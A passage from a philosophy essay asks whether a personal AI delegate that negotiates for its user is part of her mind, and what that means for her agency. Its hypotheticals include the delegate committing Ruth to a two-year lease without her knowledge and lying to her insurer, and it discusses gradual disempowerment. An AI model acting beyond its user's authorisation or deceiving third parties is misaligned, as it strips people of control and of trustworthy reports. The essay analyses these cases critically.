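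On this reply, Rupert does not commit the coupling-constitution fallacy, because his test does not measure coupling. The eight years in which Ruth and her delegate have shaped each other count only to the extent that they have made the two contribute together more often. However, Pat and Terry would still be two people if they supported all the same causes. The test could avoid counting them as one donor by starting from the behaviour of a single subject, but then it relies on our already knowing where one subject's behaviour ends and another's begins.

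Colin Klein raises a problem about executive control, the mechanisms that keep people on task and suppress competing responses. These mechanisms contribute to many tasks but need not be active very often alongside any particular other mechanism. Rupert answers that the relevant measure is how likely executive control is to contribute when another mechanism does. If another mechanism is helping someone write, executive control is probably helping too, since it is hard to write without staying focused. The reverse probability is low, because executive control also works with many other mechanisms. But it contributes to so many kinds of behaviour that it still appears in a great many high-probability sets.

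That helps the delegate's case, because its probabilities are lopsided in the same way. Even if all 100 negotiations count, the delegate could make up for appearing less often in each kind of behaviour by appearing in more kinds. If it appeared 12 times in each of 30 kinds, it would have 360 appearances, while a mechanism in Ruth's brain that appeared 23 times in each of 10 kinds would have 230.

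Klein also asks about light, which contributes to everything people do by sight but is surely not part of anyone's mind. Rupert can exclude oxygen because it contributes to every process in the body, including digestion, so its contribution to intelligent behaviour is not distinctive. He can't exclude light in the same way, because it contributes distinctively to vision. He once tried to exclude it by appealing to a bottleneck in perception, but he accepts that Klein could reasonably worry that this argument was circular. He now answers that a cognitive system consists of particular mechanisms that last and contribute repeatedly, whereas any given photon contributes only once.

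A delegate's records clearly last and contribute repeatedly. It is less clear whether its language model does, because Ruth's next request may go to any of thousands of machines, and the company may replace the model next year. If a mechanism has to be a particular piece of hardware, the model seems a little like light, which comes from whatever source is available. But Ruth's neurons also replace much of their material over the years, and we regard them as the same neurons because their organisation lasts. By that standard, a model that the company kept for several years could qualify whichever machines it ran on.

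### Abilities that fall out of use

Felipe de Brigard objects that the test cannot cope with change over time. As people age, they rely less on areas at the back of the brain for certain tasks and more on areas at the front. He thinks this is a problem partly because he takes the test to depend on how often mechanisms have been active. Rupert replies that he isn't looking for a fixed set of mechanisms that a person must use for each task, and that conditional probability is different from frequency. Rupert has been to only two concerts by the band Yes, and the singer Jon Anderson performed at both, so the probability of his seeing Anderson, given that he is at a Yes concert, is 1. He has seen police officers in Seattle thousands of times, but he has seen so many elsewhere that the probability of his being in Seattle, given that he sees police, is only about 0.25.

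Rupert accepts that part of the criticism survives. A person's history may contain too few cases to be informative, or cases from before her brain changed. But he argues that disuse removes a mechanism from the system fairly quickly. Suppose that, for one kind of task, an old mechanism is highly likely to contribute given that any one of twelve others does, and each of the twelve is highly likely to contribute given that the old one does. Counting only pairs, the old mechanism appears in 24 high conditional probabilities. Then a new mechanism replaces it, and the other twelve stay in use. The probability of each of the twelve given the old mechanism may stay high, because they were all active when it was. But the probability of the old mechanism given any of the twelve falls towards zero. It now appears in only 12 high conditional probabilities, which may be too few for it to count as part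 of the system.

Rupert writes about ageing brains, but the arithmetic would also apply to Ruth. Suppose she used to judge for herself what rent was fair, and this ability worked with twelve others, such as remembering last year's rent and putting a request politely. She still writes to landlords herself, but the delegate now tells her what is fair, so the twelve other abilities work with the delegate instead of her own judgement. Her sense of a fair rent could then stop being part of her cognitive system while the delegate remained part of it.

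The result is different if she hands over negotiation entirely, because she then stops using all thirteen abilities for it at once. Since no new cases involve any of them, the probabilities among them stay as they were when she bargained for herself. So if we go by her actual history, giving up part of a skill can remove that part from her cognitive system, while giving up the whole skill removes nothing, which seems backwards.

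Rupert's amendment in reply to de Brigard would help here. He proposes considering what mechanisms would contribute in various possible situations as well as what they have contributed. One could look at the subject's life in possible worlds very like the actual one, and perhaps average over them. An ageing person's old mechanism stays in the system if it is still "wired up and ready to go", but its appearances fall from 24 to 0 if it can no longer contribute. Rupert also suggests discounting probabilities that rest on very few cases, as statisticians do.

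With this amendment, Ruth keeps her ability to bargain as long as she would still bargain competently when she had to. The Polish study of doctors who worked without AI after getting used to it would then be evidence of whether their own abilities were still part of them.

The result of Rupert's test depends largely on which possible situations we consider. In most situations very like the actual one, Ruth still has her delegate and lets it bargain, so her own ability would seldom contribute even if she had never lost it. In situations where the delegate has broken down, her ability contributes instead. Rupert says only that the situations should be realistic, and both kinds are realistic for a person with a delegate.

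### The self as the whole system

Clark sometimes resists saying that the self extends along with the mind. That position is harder for Rupert to take, because he identifies the self with the whole cognitive system. If Ruth's delegate passed his test, it would be part of Ruth herself. So although Rupert is a leading critic of extended cognition, his theory would support a stronger conclusion about such a delegate than Clark's does.

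Rupert argues for this view from the variety of things people do. Someone who has raised children, cooked a meal, written a paper or pitched a no-hitter can say "I did it!" These achievements draw on reasoning, memory, language, perception, social skill and control of movement. Rupert can find no principled boundary around the mechanisms involved that is narrower than the whole cognitive system. Other philosophers identify the self with the part that tells stories about a person's life, or the part that manages information. On such a view, a delegate could be part of Ruth's cognitive system but not part of her self. Rupert concedes in a footnote that his remarks are far from a conclusive argument against all such views.

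Rupert's argument, like his test, starts with things the person did and looks for the mechanisms behind them. It doesn't follow that the person did everything any one of those mechanisms brings about. Ruth can say "I did it!" about the letter to her brother, which took six rounds of drafting. Knowing that the self is the whole cognitive system doesn't tell us whether she can say the same about the lease, which is the question we started with.

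The view also has a consequence for self-knowledge. According to an abstract in PhilPeople's *Robert D. Rupert*, he holds that the cognitive system is full of reliable indicators of its own properties, and that these may count as self-knowledge even when they are not beliefs. If the delegate were part of Ruth's cognitive system, its record that she refuses invitations every January might count as her self-knowledge, even if she had never noticed the pattern. Most people would attribute that knowledge only to the delegate.

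Rupert denies that there is a personal level, which many philosophers take to be a domain of beliefs, reasons and actions that belong to whole persons and that we can study largely without cognitive science. On his view, then, everyday knowledge of who did what can't replace all this counting. He discusses Marco Perugini's research on how people's stated attitudes and their implicit ones, which psychologists measure indirectly, affect behaviour. For snacks, stated attitudes best explained deliberate choices and implicit attitudes best explained quick ones. For smoking, the two interacted, so the effect of someone's implicit attitude on whether she smoked depended on her stated attitude. Perugini's models treat both kinds of attitude as causes of behaviour and place neither on a higher level.

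Rupert treats actions the same way. A driver who raises her arm may be greeting a friend or signalling a turn. Defenders of the personal level say we can tell these apart only by seeing the movement as expressing a person's intention, but Rupert says we can do so by their causes. Signalling results from representations of the traffic and the rules of the road, together with a goal of telling other drivers where the car is going. Waving results from a representation of the friend and a goal of being seen by that friend.

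This could explain why the delegate's message to the landlord counted as renewing a lease and not as a stray piece of text. The delegate had a record of the lease, an estimate of the rent and, presumably, something like a goal of keeping the flat. But the same causes would be present if the delegate were a separate agent, so we can't tell from Rupert's account whose action it was.

His 2026 article, *Mixed‐resource modeling meets the philosophy of mind*, extends the case against a personal level. It argues that the success of mixed models should also change how philosophers treat other problems, such as how a person can think about the same thing in two ways without realising it is the same thing. The argument concerns how to explain behaviour rather than where a cognitive system ends, so it seems to leave the co-contribution test unchanged. But it makes it harder for either side to settle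 the lease case by insisting that *she* renewed it or that *she* did not, a move Rupert calls the "argument from the italicized pronoun".

It also means that we can't determine what belongs to Ruth's mind by looking at what appears in the best explanation of where she lives. A good explanation might include her resolution about winter, her unnoticed dislike of low ceilings, the weight her delegate gives to price, and rents across the city, but nobody thinks the rents are part of Ruth. To decide whether the delegate is part of her, Rupert would still need his test, and someone would still have to say which of the 100 negotiations were hers.

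## What each answer implies for the claim that agency is preserved

Defenders of delegates may think they can avoid sorting negotiations into Ruth's and the delegate's. They can say that Ruth simply is the pair, so whatever the pair does is her doing. The argument from parthood then runs as follows:

1. Ruth and her delegate together form, hold and revise aims, and they bring about actions because of them.
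2. Ruth is that pair.
3. So Ruth forms, holds and revises aims and acts on them. In other words, she has kept her agency.

Critics of extended cognition attack the second premise. If Rupert or Adams and Aizawa are right, Ruth is one member of the pair and the delegate is something she relies on, so the pair's decisions are not necessarily hers.

Someone who accepts extended cognition can reject the premise too. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) hold that what makes up a thinking process and what makes up an agent are separate questions. To answer the second, they say, we have to ask things like whether the person is in control or whether something is manipulating her. They borrow Hernández-Orallo and Vold's distinction between an extended agent and a collective agent. An extended agent is a person together with an "AI-extender", a device that does part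 of her thinking but has no autonomy. A delivery robot is too independent to be an extender, and so, presumably, is a delegate that bargains while its principal is asleep. So Ruth and the delegate may have been an extended agent when they wrote to her brother, but when the lease was renewed they were a collective agent, of which Ruth was only one member.

The premise also has odd results when the delegate does something wrong. Suppose it lied to Ruth's insurer. If Ruth is the pair, then Ruth lied, and wiping the delegate's records would punish her. Before blaming her, most people would want to know whether she had any idea what the delegate was saying.

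### A pair that hardly needs its human

Even if Ruth is the pair, the pair can remain an agent while its human member contributes less and less. We can track her contribution using Chai and Railton's seven capacities, which include pursuing goals, planning and learning. At first, she noticed when her lease was ending, knew what she wanted and compared the options. Suppose the delegate takes over watching the market, then comparing flats, then learning from past mistakes. Eventually it also proposes new aims for her, based on what has suited similar people, and adopts them unless she objects. The pair has all seven capacities at every stage, and probably has them to a greater degree at the end than at the beginning, but by then the human member contributes little beyond occasional approval.

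Ruth's contribution might even make the pair less capable. Chai and Railton discuss AlphaZero, a system that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers argued that it played better as they removed human input. If housing were like chess in this respect, the pair would be most capable once Ruth stopped interfering, and the argument from parthood would imply that her agency had grown.

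A defender could answer that a pair in which one member does so little is no longer a single agent. That seems reasonable, but the defender then has to say how much Ruth must contribute and what kind of contribution counts. If she met that requirement, she would seem to keep her agency even if the delegate were not part of her.

### Four people without delegates

The argument from parthood relies on the inference that if something is part of a person, she keeps her agency when it acts. Some opponents of delegates make the reverse inference, that because the delegate is not part of Ruth, she gives up her agency when she lets it decide. Four cases without any AI count against both inferences.

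| | She keeps her agency | She loses some of it |
|---|---|---|
| What acts is part of her | A pianist's trained skill finds the notes | A compulsion sends a woman back to check the stove thirty times |
| What acts is not part of her | A solicitor sells a client's house on her instructions | A guardian sells an elderly woman's house against her wishes |

Being part of a person is not enough for something to preserve her agency. A compulsion to check the stove is as much a part of the woman who has it as a pianist's skill is of the pianist. The pianist does not choose each finger movement, and would play badly if she tried, but she uses her skill to play a piece she has chosen, and she can slow down or stop. The woman with the compulsion keeps going back to check the stove even though she knows it is off and wants to leave the house.

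A delegate also doesn't have to be part of the person to preserve her agency. The client who sells her house through a solicitor would have much less control over her affairs if she had to do the conveyancing herself. The guardian may have looked after the elderly woman for years and know her far better than any solicitor would, but he has still taken the decision away from her.

None of the tests for parthood measures whether a person stands behind the thing being tested. Something can have the right function, be closely coupled to her and contribute to many kinds of behaviour even if she hates it. A defender might say that a compulsion is not truly part of her because she rejects it, but "part of her" would then mean something like "something she stands behind".

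If the delegate were part of Ruth, nobody could object that the lease was someone else's decision. She also would not need to have authorised the delegate, just as nobody has to authorise their own memory. But she could still object that the delegate was not responding to what she wanted when it made the decision.

### Extenders that help and extenders that take over

Telakivi and colleagues reach a similar result by imagining six people with AI-extenders. On the account they adopt, a moral agent can make free choices, can deliberate about what she ought to do in light of moral reasons, and is motivated and able to act on her deliberation. Three of the six people each gain one of these capacities. Mari has a severe personality disorder, and a shirt that improves her impulse control lets her choose freely. Riku cannot read other people's emotions and often fails to notice that he has upset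 someone, so he wears a helmet that analyzes their faces and voices. Lisa is depressed and can't get herself to do what she has decided to do, so she gets a device that raises her dopamine and endorphin levels when she is trying to act.

The other three lose something. Jari's memory enhancer shows him vivid events that never happened, and he begins to base moral decisions on them. Sari buys a device that tells her the right thing to do, but she stops caring about doing it because the prompts do not feel like hers. Reko's case is closest to Ruth's. His app plans his day, drafts his replies and sometimes advises him to drop a task. It works well until he finds that his choices come from the app.

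Telakivi and colleagues notice that we describe these cases differently, although both involve a person and a device that does some of his thinking. We say that Riku and his helmet together make up a moral agent, but that Reko is a moral agent whom his app is suppressing, which puts the app outside him. They suggest that this difference may be justified, because we can start from the capacities that make someone a moral agent and count whatever supplies them as part of the agent.

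If so, we would have to know that a delegate had preserved Ruth's agency before we could call it part of her as an agent, so we could not use its being part of her as evidence that her agency was preserved. A defender of the argument from parthood could instead decide what is part of a person by looking only at how she thinks. But then Reko's app may be as much a part of him as Riku's helmet is of Riku, even though the app has undermined Reko's agency.

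These devices are imaginary. Reko's app prompts him all day, so he at least realises that something is wrong. Ruth's delegate rarely interrupts her, so she might feel freer than Reko while deciding less. Her sense of being in charge therefore isn't a reliable guide to whether she is.

### Trust and scrutiny

Under Clark and Chalmers's conditions, the delegate counts as part of Ruth's mind only if she accepts the information it gives her more or less automatically. This creates a further difficulty, because she seems to need to check that information to keep control of the delegate. Checking more gives her more control but makes the delegate less like a part of her.

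Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, conclude that a language model used well is "consulted, not extended". They cite a 2024 finding that language models' stated confidence was mostly 80 to 100%, whether or not their answers were right. A sensible person therefore checks a model's answers, whereas Otto doesn't check his notebook. Margondai and colleagues prefer to call such systems AI extenders, a category that doesn't require automatic acceptance. They think the important questions are how using AI affects what a person can do without it, and what she and the AI can achieve together.

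Their argument depends on how trustworthy the models are. If a delegate were nearly always right and clearly warned when it might be wrong, it could be sensible to accept its answers automatically on factual matters, such as the price of flats in Ruth's street. It is less clear what being right would mean when the delegate decides how much her freedom to move is worth.

The best reply to Margondai and colleagues is that people also monitor their own memories. If Ruth's memory of locking the back door is strangely faint, she goes back to check, but the memory is still part of her. Automatic acceptance must therefore mean believing something unless there is a reason to doubt it, and Ruth could treat her delegate this way. Clark apparently wants people to monitor their AI systems to some degree too. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he recommends "extended cognitive hygiene", critical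 practices that help ensure that the thinking people hand over to AI improves their own thinking rather than degrading it.

The reply shows that trust and scrutiny are compatible, but it does not make scrutiny easy. A doubtful memory often feels faint or hesitant, while a language model can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one. Ruth may notice a mistake only if it conflicts with something she knows, and the longer she leaves her housing to the delegate, the less she will know about housing. She may also lose control over what she checks and thinks about if the delegate chooses what goes into her weekly summary. *Doom Researching* uses "disruptive offloading" for cases where AI replaces the reflection that makes up a person's intellectual agency, as when a researcher lets it determine which questions matter and what to conclude.

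One remedy would be for Ruth to pick a few of the delegate's decisions at random each month, ask for the reasons and the alternatives, and trust it the rest of the time. These checks would not by themselves make the delegate any less a part of her, just as testing her memory with a monthly quiz would not make it any less hers. But they would help only if she could judge the reasons, which would be hard if the delegate were much cleverer than she is.

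### Injury, damage or bribery

Suppose someone breaks into the delegate and erases eight years of records. Here it could matter a lot whether the delegate is part of Ruth. Carter and Palermos, in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition* (2016), give what they call the Argument for Extended Assault:

1. Intentionally harming a part of a person that is responsible for her mental or other faculties is personal assault.
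2. If extended cognition is true, outside devices can partly constitute her mental faculties, provided they are properly integrated with her.
3. So intentionally compromising an integrated device plausibly counts as personal assault.

They support the first premise with a British legal precedent under which bodily injury may include injury to parts of the body responsible for a person's "mental and other faculties". To show what integration involves, they imagine a malicious program that ruins two people's laptops. One person has just bought his laptop, while the other has spent two years arranging its folders, shortcuts and settings to suit the way he works. They think only the second has been assaulted.

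Carter and Palermos also discuss Neil Harbisson, who was born unable to see colours and hears them through a device attached to his skull. In 2012 police officers who thought he was filming them tried to pull it off. Carter and Palermos think it would have been assault if the officers had damaged the device and scrambled the colours he heard, even without touching the rest of him. It is hard to disagree, but some of our reaction may be explained by the device being fixed to his head, whereas someone who deletes a file in a data centre does not touch Ruth's body.

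On their account, a device is integrated when it and the person continuously affect each other. Phone numbers saved on a SIM card do not qualify, because the person only looks them up. The account could therefore exclude the delegate's record of Ruth's resolutions, even though that record best met Clark and Chalmers's conditions. It could still include the exchange in which she and the delegate drafted a letter. The account also faces Adams and Aizawa's thermostat objection.

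Carter and Palermos answer the objection that a laptop can be replaced by arguing that destroying someone's bionic limb would still be assault, even if such limbs became as good as natural ones and as easy to replace as laptops. They also expect that people will one day need "technotherapy" to learn to work with a replacement for a lost device. Where backups make hardware easy to replace, they worry instead about attacks on people's online accounts, and suggest that the companies holding those accounts may have greater duties than anyone has recognised. They conclude only that extended assault deserves serious consideration.

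Others have taken the idea further. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* quotes Chalmers as saying that if a phone is part of him, stealing it is "more akin to assault" than to theft. Palermos's later book, *Cyborg Rights*, applies the argument to mental privacy and mental integrity. In his *Review of Cyborg Rights*, Capriati (2026) warns that this could lead to an "undue assimilation" of things the law should keep apart.

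Suppose an intruder secretly makes Ruth's delegate favour landlords. This resembles drugging her if the delegate is part of her, tampering with a shopkeeper's scales if it is a resource, and bribing her solicitor if it is a second agent. All three are serious wrongs, and they frustrate her aims in much the same way. The choice between these views would probably affect what she could sue for and how severely a court punished the intruder, but she has a grievance even if the delegate is not part of her.

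The views differ more over whether a company may withdraw a delegate. A company can normally stop supplying a service when the customer stops paying, and a solicitor can resign after giving notice, but nobody may repossess part of a person over an unpaid bill. If delegates were parts of people, companies might have to support them for life or hand over working copies. But companies might welcome being able to tell Ruth that the two-year lease was her own mistake because the delegate was part of her.

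### Who has to justify what

Companies already withdraw systems that people rely on. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) discusses OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026, which affected an estimated 800,000 users. Many protested, and Bye and Kuhlmann object that critics treated the protests as evidence of unhealthy dependence rather than as testimony about what people had lost. They argue that anyone who systematically disrupts an environment in which people reason owes those people a justification in proportion to what the disruption cuts off.

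Bye and Kuhlmann say that this claim "does not require settling where coupling ends and constitution begins". It holds even if the system is only scaffolding that supports a person's thinking from outside. But they say that institutions need a much stronger justification as the target of an intervention shifts from a tool to a person. So if Ruth's delegate were part of her, the company would need a stronger justification for withdrawing it, though it would have to give her some justification either way.

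They add that users are often uniquely placed to provide evidence about whether a system extends their thinking, supports it or makes them harmfully dependent. Ruth knows things about her delegate that no one at the company does. But if the delegate had weakened her judgment, she might also be worse at judging its effect on her, so her testimony shouldn't be the only evidence.

A company that says its delegate preserves people's agency could argue that the delegate is part of its user. But it would then have to defend a contested theory of the mind and also show that this part responds to what the user wants. It would be simpler to show directly that the delegate responds to what she wants.

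### Credit and dependence

If the delegate gets Ruth a lower rent, is Ruth a good negotiator, or does she only have one acting for her? Caroline King thinks questions like this matter a great deal for people with learning disabilities. *Rejecting the extended cognition moral narrative* (Cassinadri and Fasoli, 2023) discusses her example of Dana, a student who needs a diagram-making tool to plan and make decisions. King argues that on the embedded view Dana does only what her neurons do, so Dana gets less credit the more she relies on the tool. King believes this marginalises people like Dana, and that we therefore have an ethical reason to prefer the extended view.

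Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza made a similar argument in 2022. They think the debate between extended and embedded cognition has reached a stalemate, so we can let our moral preferences guide our choice. They prefer the extended view because it treats tools as becoming part of people, who can become smarter as a result, whereas on the embedded view people seem diminished by their tools.

Cassinadri and Fasoli answer that neither view has these moral consequences by itself. King's conclusion follows only if we also assume that someone who does less without help is worth less. They see no reason to accept that assumption and consider it ableist, and they point out that even people we think of as independent have relied on a long history of support. If we drop the assumption, we can say without insulting Dana that she needs her tool and uses it well.

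They seem right. A simpler problem is that the moral benefits of a theory of the mind are not evidence that it is true. It might be nice for Ruth if she had decided on the two-year lease, but that doesn't show that she did.

Their argument also helps defenders of delegates, because it shows that depending on something doesn't by itself reduce a person's agency. Ruth might be unable to manage her affairs without the delegate, just as she might be unable to read without glasses, but her glasses don't choose what she reads. Opponents of delegates should worry less about how much she needs the delegate and more about which decisions she no longer makes.

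We can often give people credit without deciding whether the tools they use are part of their minds. Telakivi and colleagues describe Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD who sometimes bullies his teammates when he is anxious. He gets a smartwatch that detects rising anxiety and reminds him to calm down, and his behaviour improves. They ask whether he deserves less praise now that self-control is easier. He surely deserves some for wearing the watch and doing what it suggests, whether or not it is part of him. Likewise, Ruth deserves credit for the lower rent to the extent that she chose her delegate well and gave it good instructions.

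In 2007, Neil Levy offered a more general way to avoid the dispute, his ethical parity principle. Its strong form says that because the mind extends into the world, changing the things people think with is, other things being equal, ethically on a par with changing their brains. The weak form, which does not assume that the mind extends, says that if the same reason for objecting applies to changing someone's brain and to changing something outside it, we should object to both equally. For example, if drugging Ruth to make her accept higher rents would be wrong because it would bypass her judgment, then secretly altering her delegate to accept them would be wrong for the same reason.

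Telakivi and colleagues report that Clowes, Smart and Heersmink also think the main open questions about responsibility, autonomy, privacy and manipulation stay the same whichever view we take. That is probably true of whether Ruth keeps her agency. It is less true of assault and withdrawal, because laws treat people and property differently, and courts sometimes have to rule before philosophers find a principle that covers both.

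### Keeping control

If parthood does not preserve agency, something else has to. The obvious candidate is control. On an account of this kind, Ruth keeps her agency when she acts through a delegate if three things are true:

- She has endorsed the arrangement and understands what it allows the delegate to do.
- She can correct the delegate, in time for the correction to make a difference.
- She can stop using it without losing the ability to run her life.

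These conditions explain the four cases, and whether the thing that acts is part of the person makes no difference. The pianist can change how she plays and the client can instruct or dismiss her solicitor, but the woman with the compulsion can't stop it and the elderly woman can't overrule her guardian.

Some proposals for designing AI agents already take this approach. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) distinguishes autonomous agents, which pursue their own goals, from delegated agents, which act for a principal within limits and remain answerable to the principal. A program that plays games against itself is autonomous, and a coding agent that completes a task for a developer is delegated. A personal assistant with standing permission to act is "symbiotic", a special kind of delegated agent that is continuously coupled to its principal. Ruth's delegate would be symbiotic. The paper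 treats close coupling as one way of working for someone, in which the principal and the agent remain two parties.

*Self++* (2026), a proposal for AI assistants in extended reality, says that delegation can strengthen people's autonomy if it is transparent, adjustable and always negotiable. The user still sets the goals and gives approvals, while the AI carries out the work. *Self++* recommends this over automation that people set up and forget, because people who stay involved at important points understand the situation better and recover more easily when something unexpected happens. It also recommends that the system ask for more confirmations when a step is new or the stakes are high.

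By these standards, Ruth kept her agency when the delegate declined the conference, because it was applying a resolution she had made and could have withdrawn. It is less clear that she kept it in the case of the lease. She had allowed the delegate to manage her housing, but she may not have realised that this included committing her for two years, and she heard about the lease too late to object. A rule that the delegate must ask before committing her for more than a year would have prevented this. The rule would work equally well whether the delegate was a part of her, a resource or a second agent.

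The ability to leave is harder to protect. Telakivi and colleagues think that Reko, Jari and Sari would probably recover their lost capacities if they gave up their devices, but they warn that such devices can be addictive, that unused skills may decay and that a whole society may come to depend on the devices. Ruth could cancel her subscription today, but she might not manage without the delegate if she no longer knew how to bargain or if the company kept her records. A right to leave would therefore be more useful to her if she could take the records to another delegate and still did some things for herself.

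The account also has trouble with delegates that shape what people want. If a delegate had advised Ruth since childhood, she might endorse it largely because it had taught her to. Parents also shape what their children want, and we don't usually say that adults who approve of their upbringing lack agency. But most parents eventually stop advising their children on everything, and children meet people who disagree with their parents. The delegate could arrange for Ruth to hear good arguments against its advice, but she would have to trust it to choose them fairly.

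Ruth would also need to understand what she was endorsing. A patient can give informed consent to an operation she couldn't perform, because she knows roughly what it is for and what might go wrong. Ruth could endorse a very clever delegate in the same way if she understood the kind of life it was steering her towards. But if it also chose among kinds of life for reasons she couldn't follow, it is unclear what she would be endorsing.

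### When everyone has a delegate

Control over one's own delegate might not be enough to preserve a person's agency. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over economies, cultures and governments without any AI system seizing power. These institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work, thought and cooperation. If AI could replace people in more of these roles, the institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want. Each replacement might make sense by itself, and anyone who refused to make it might fall behind competitors who did.

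Ruth might then meet all three conditions and still have little power. She would understand her delegate, be able to correct it and be free to leave it. But if landlords' agents expected an answer within a second, she could not get a flat by bargaining for herself. If she corrected her delegate too often, she might lose flats to people who let theirs act alone. Control-based accounts are about the relation between one person and her delegate, whereas this loss would come from how all the delegates and institutions affected one another.

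The argument from parthood would do worse, because it would make the loss hard even to describe. If each delegate were part of its principal, and every principal did whatever her delegate did, people would still be running a world in which delegates settled nearly everything. Even if no human being had influenced a law in ten years, we would have to say that eight billion people had been making laws. It is much more natural to say that people had lost control, and a theory of agency should let us say so.

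Defenders of delegates have a reasonable answer to Kulveit and colleagues that doesn't depend on the delegate being part of the person. Companies and governments will use capable AI whether or not ordinary people have it. A good delegate may help a tenant stand up to a landlord who also has one, and may read contracts for a person who could never afford a lawyer. If delegates faithfully pressed for what their principals wanted, institutions would have to deal with those wants even when they no longer needed people's labour. But this would work only if people still formed their own wants and could tell whether their delegates were pursuing those wants.
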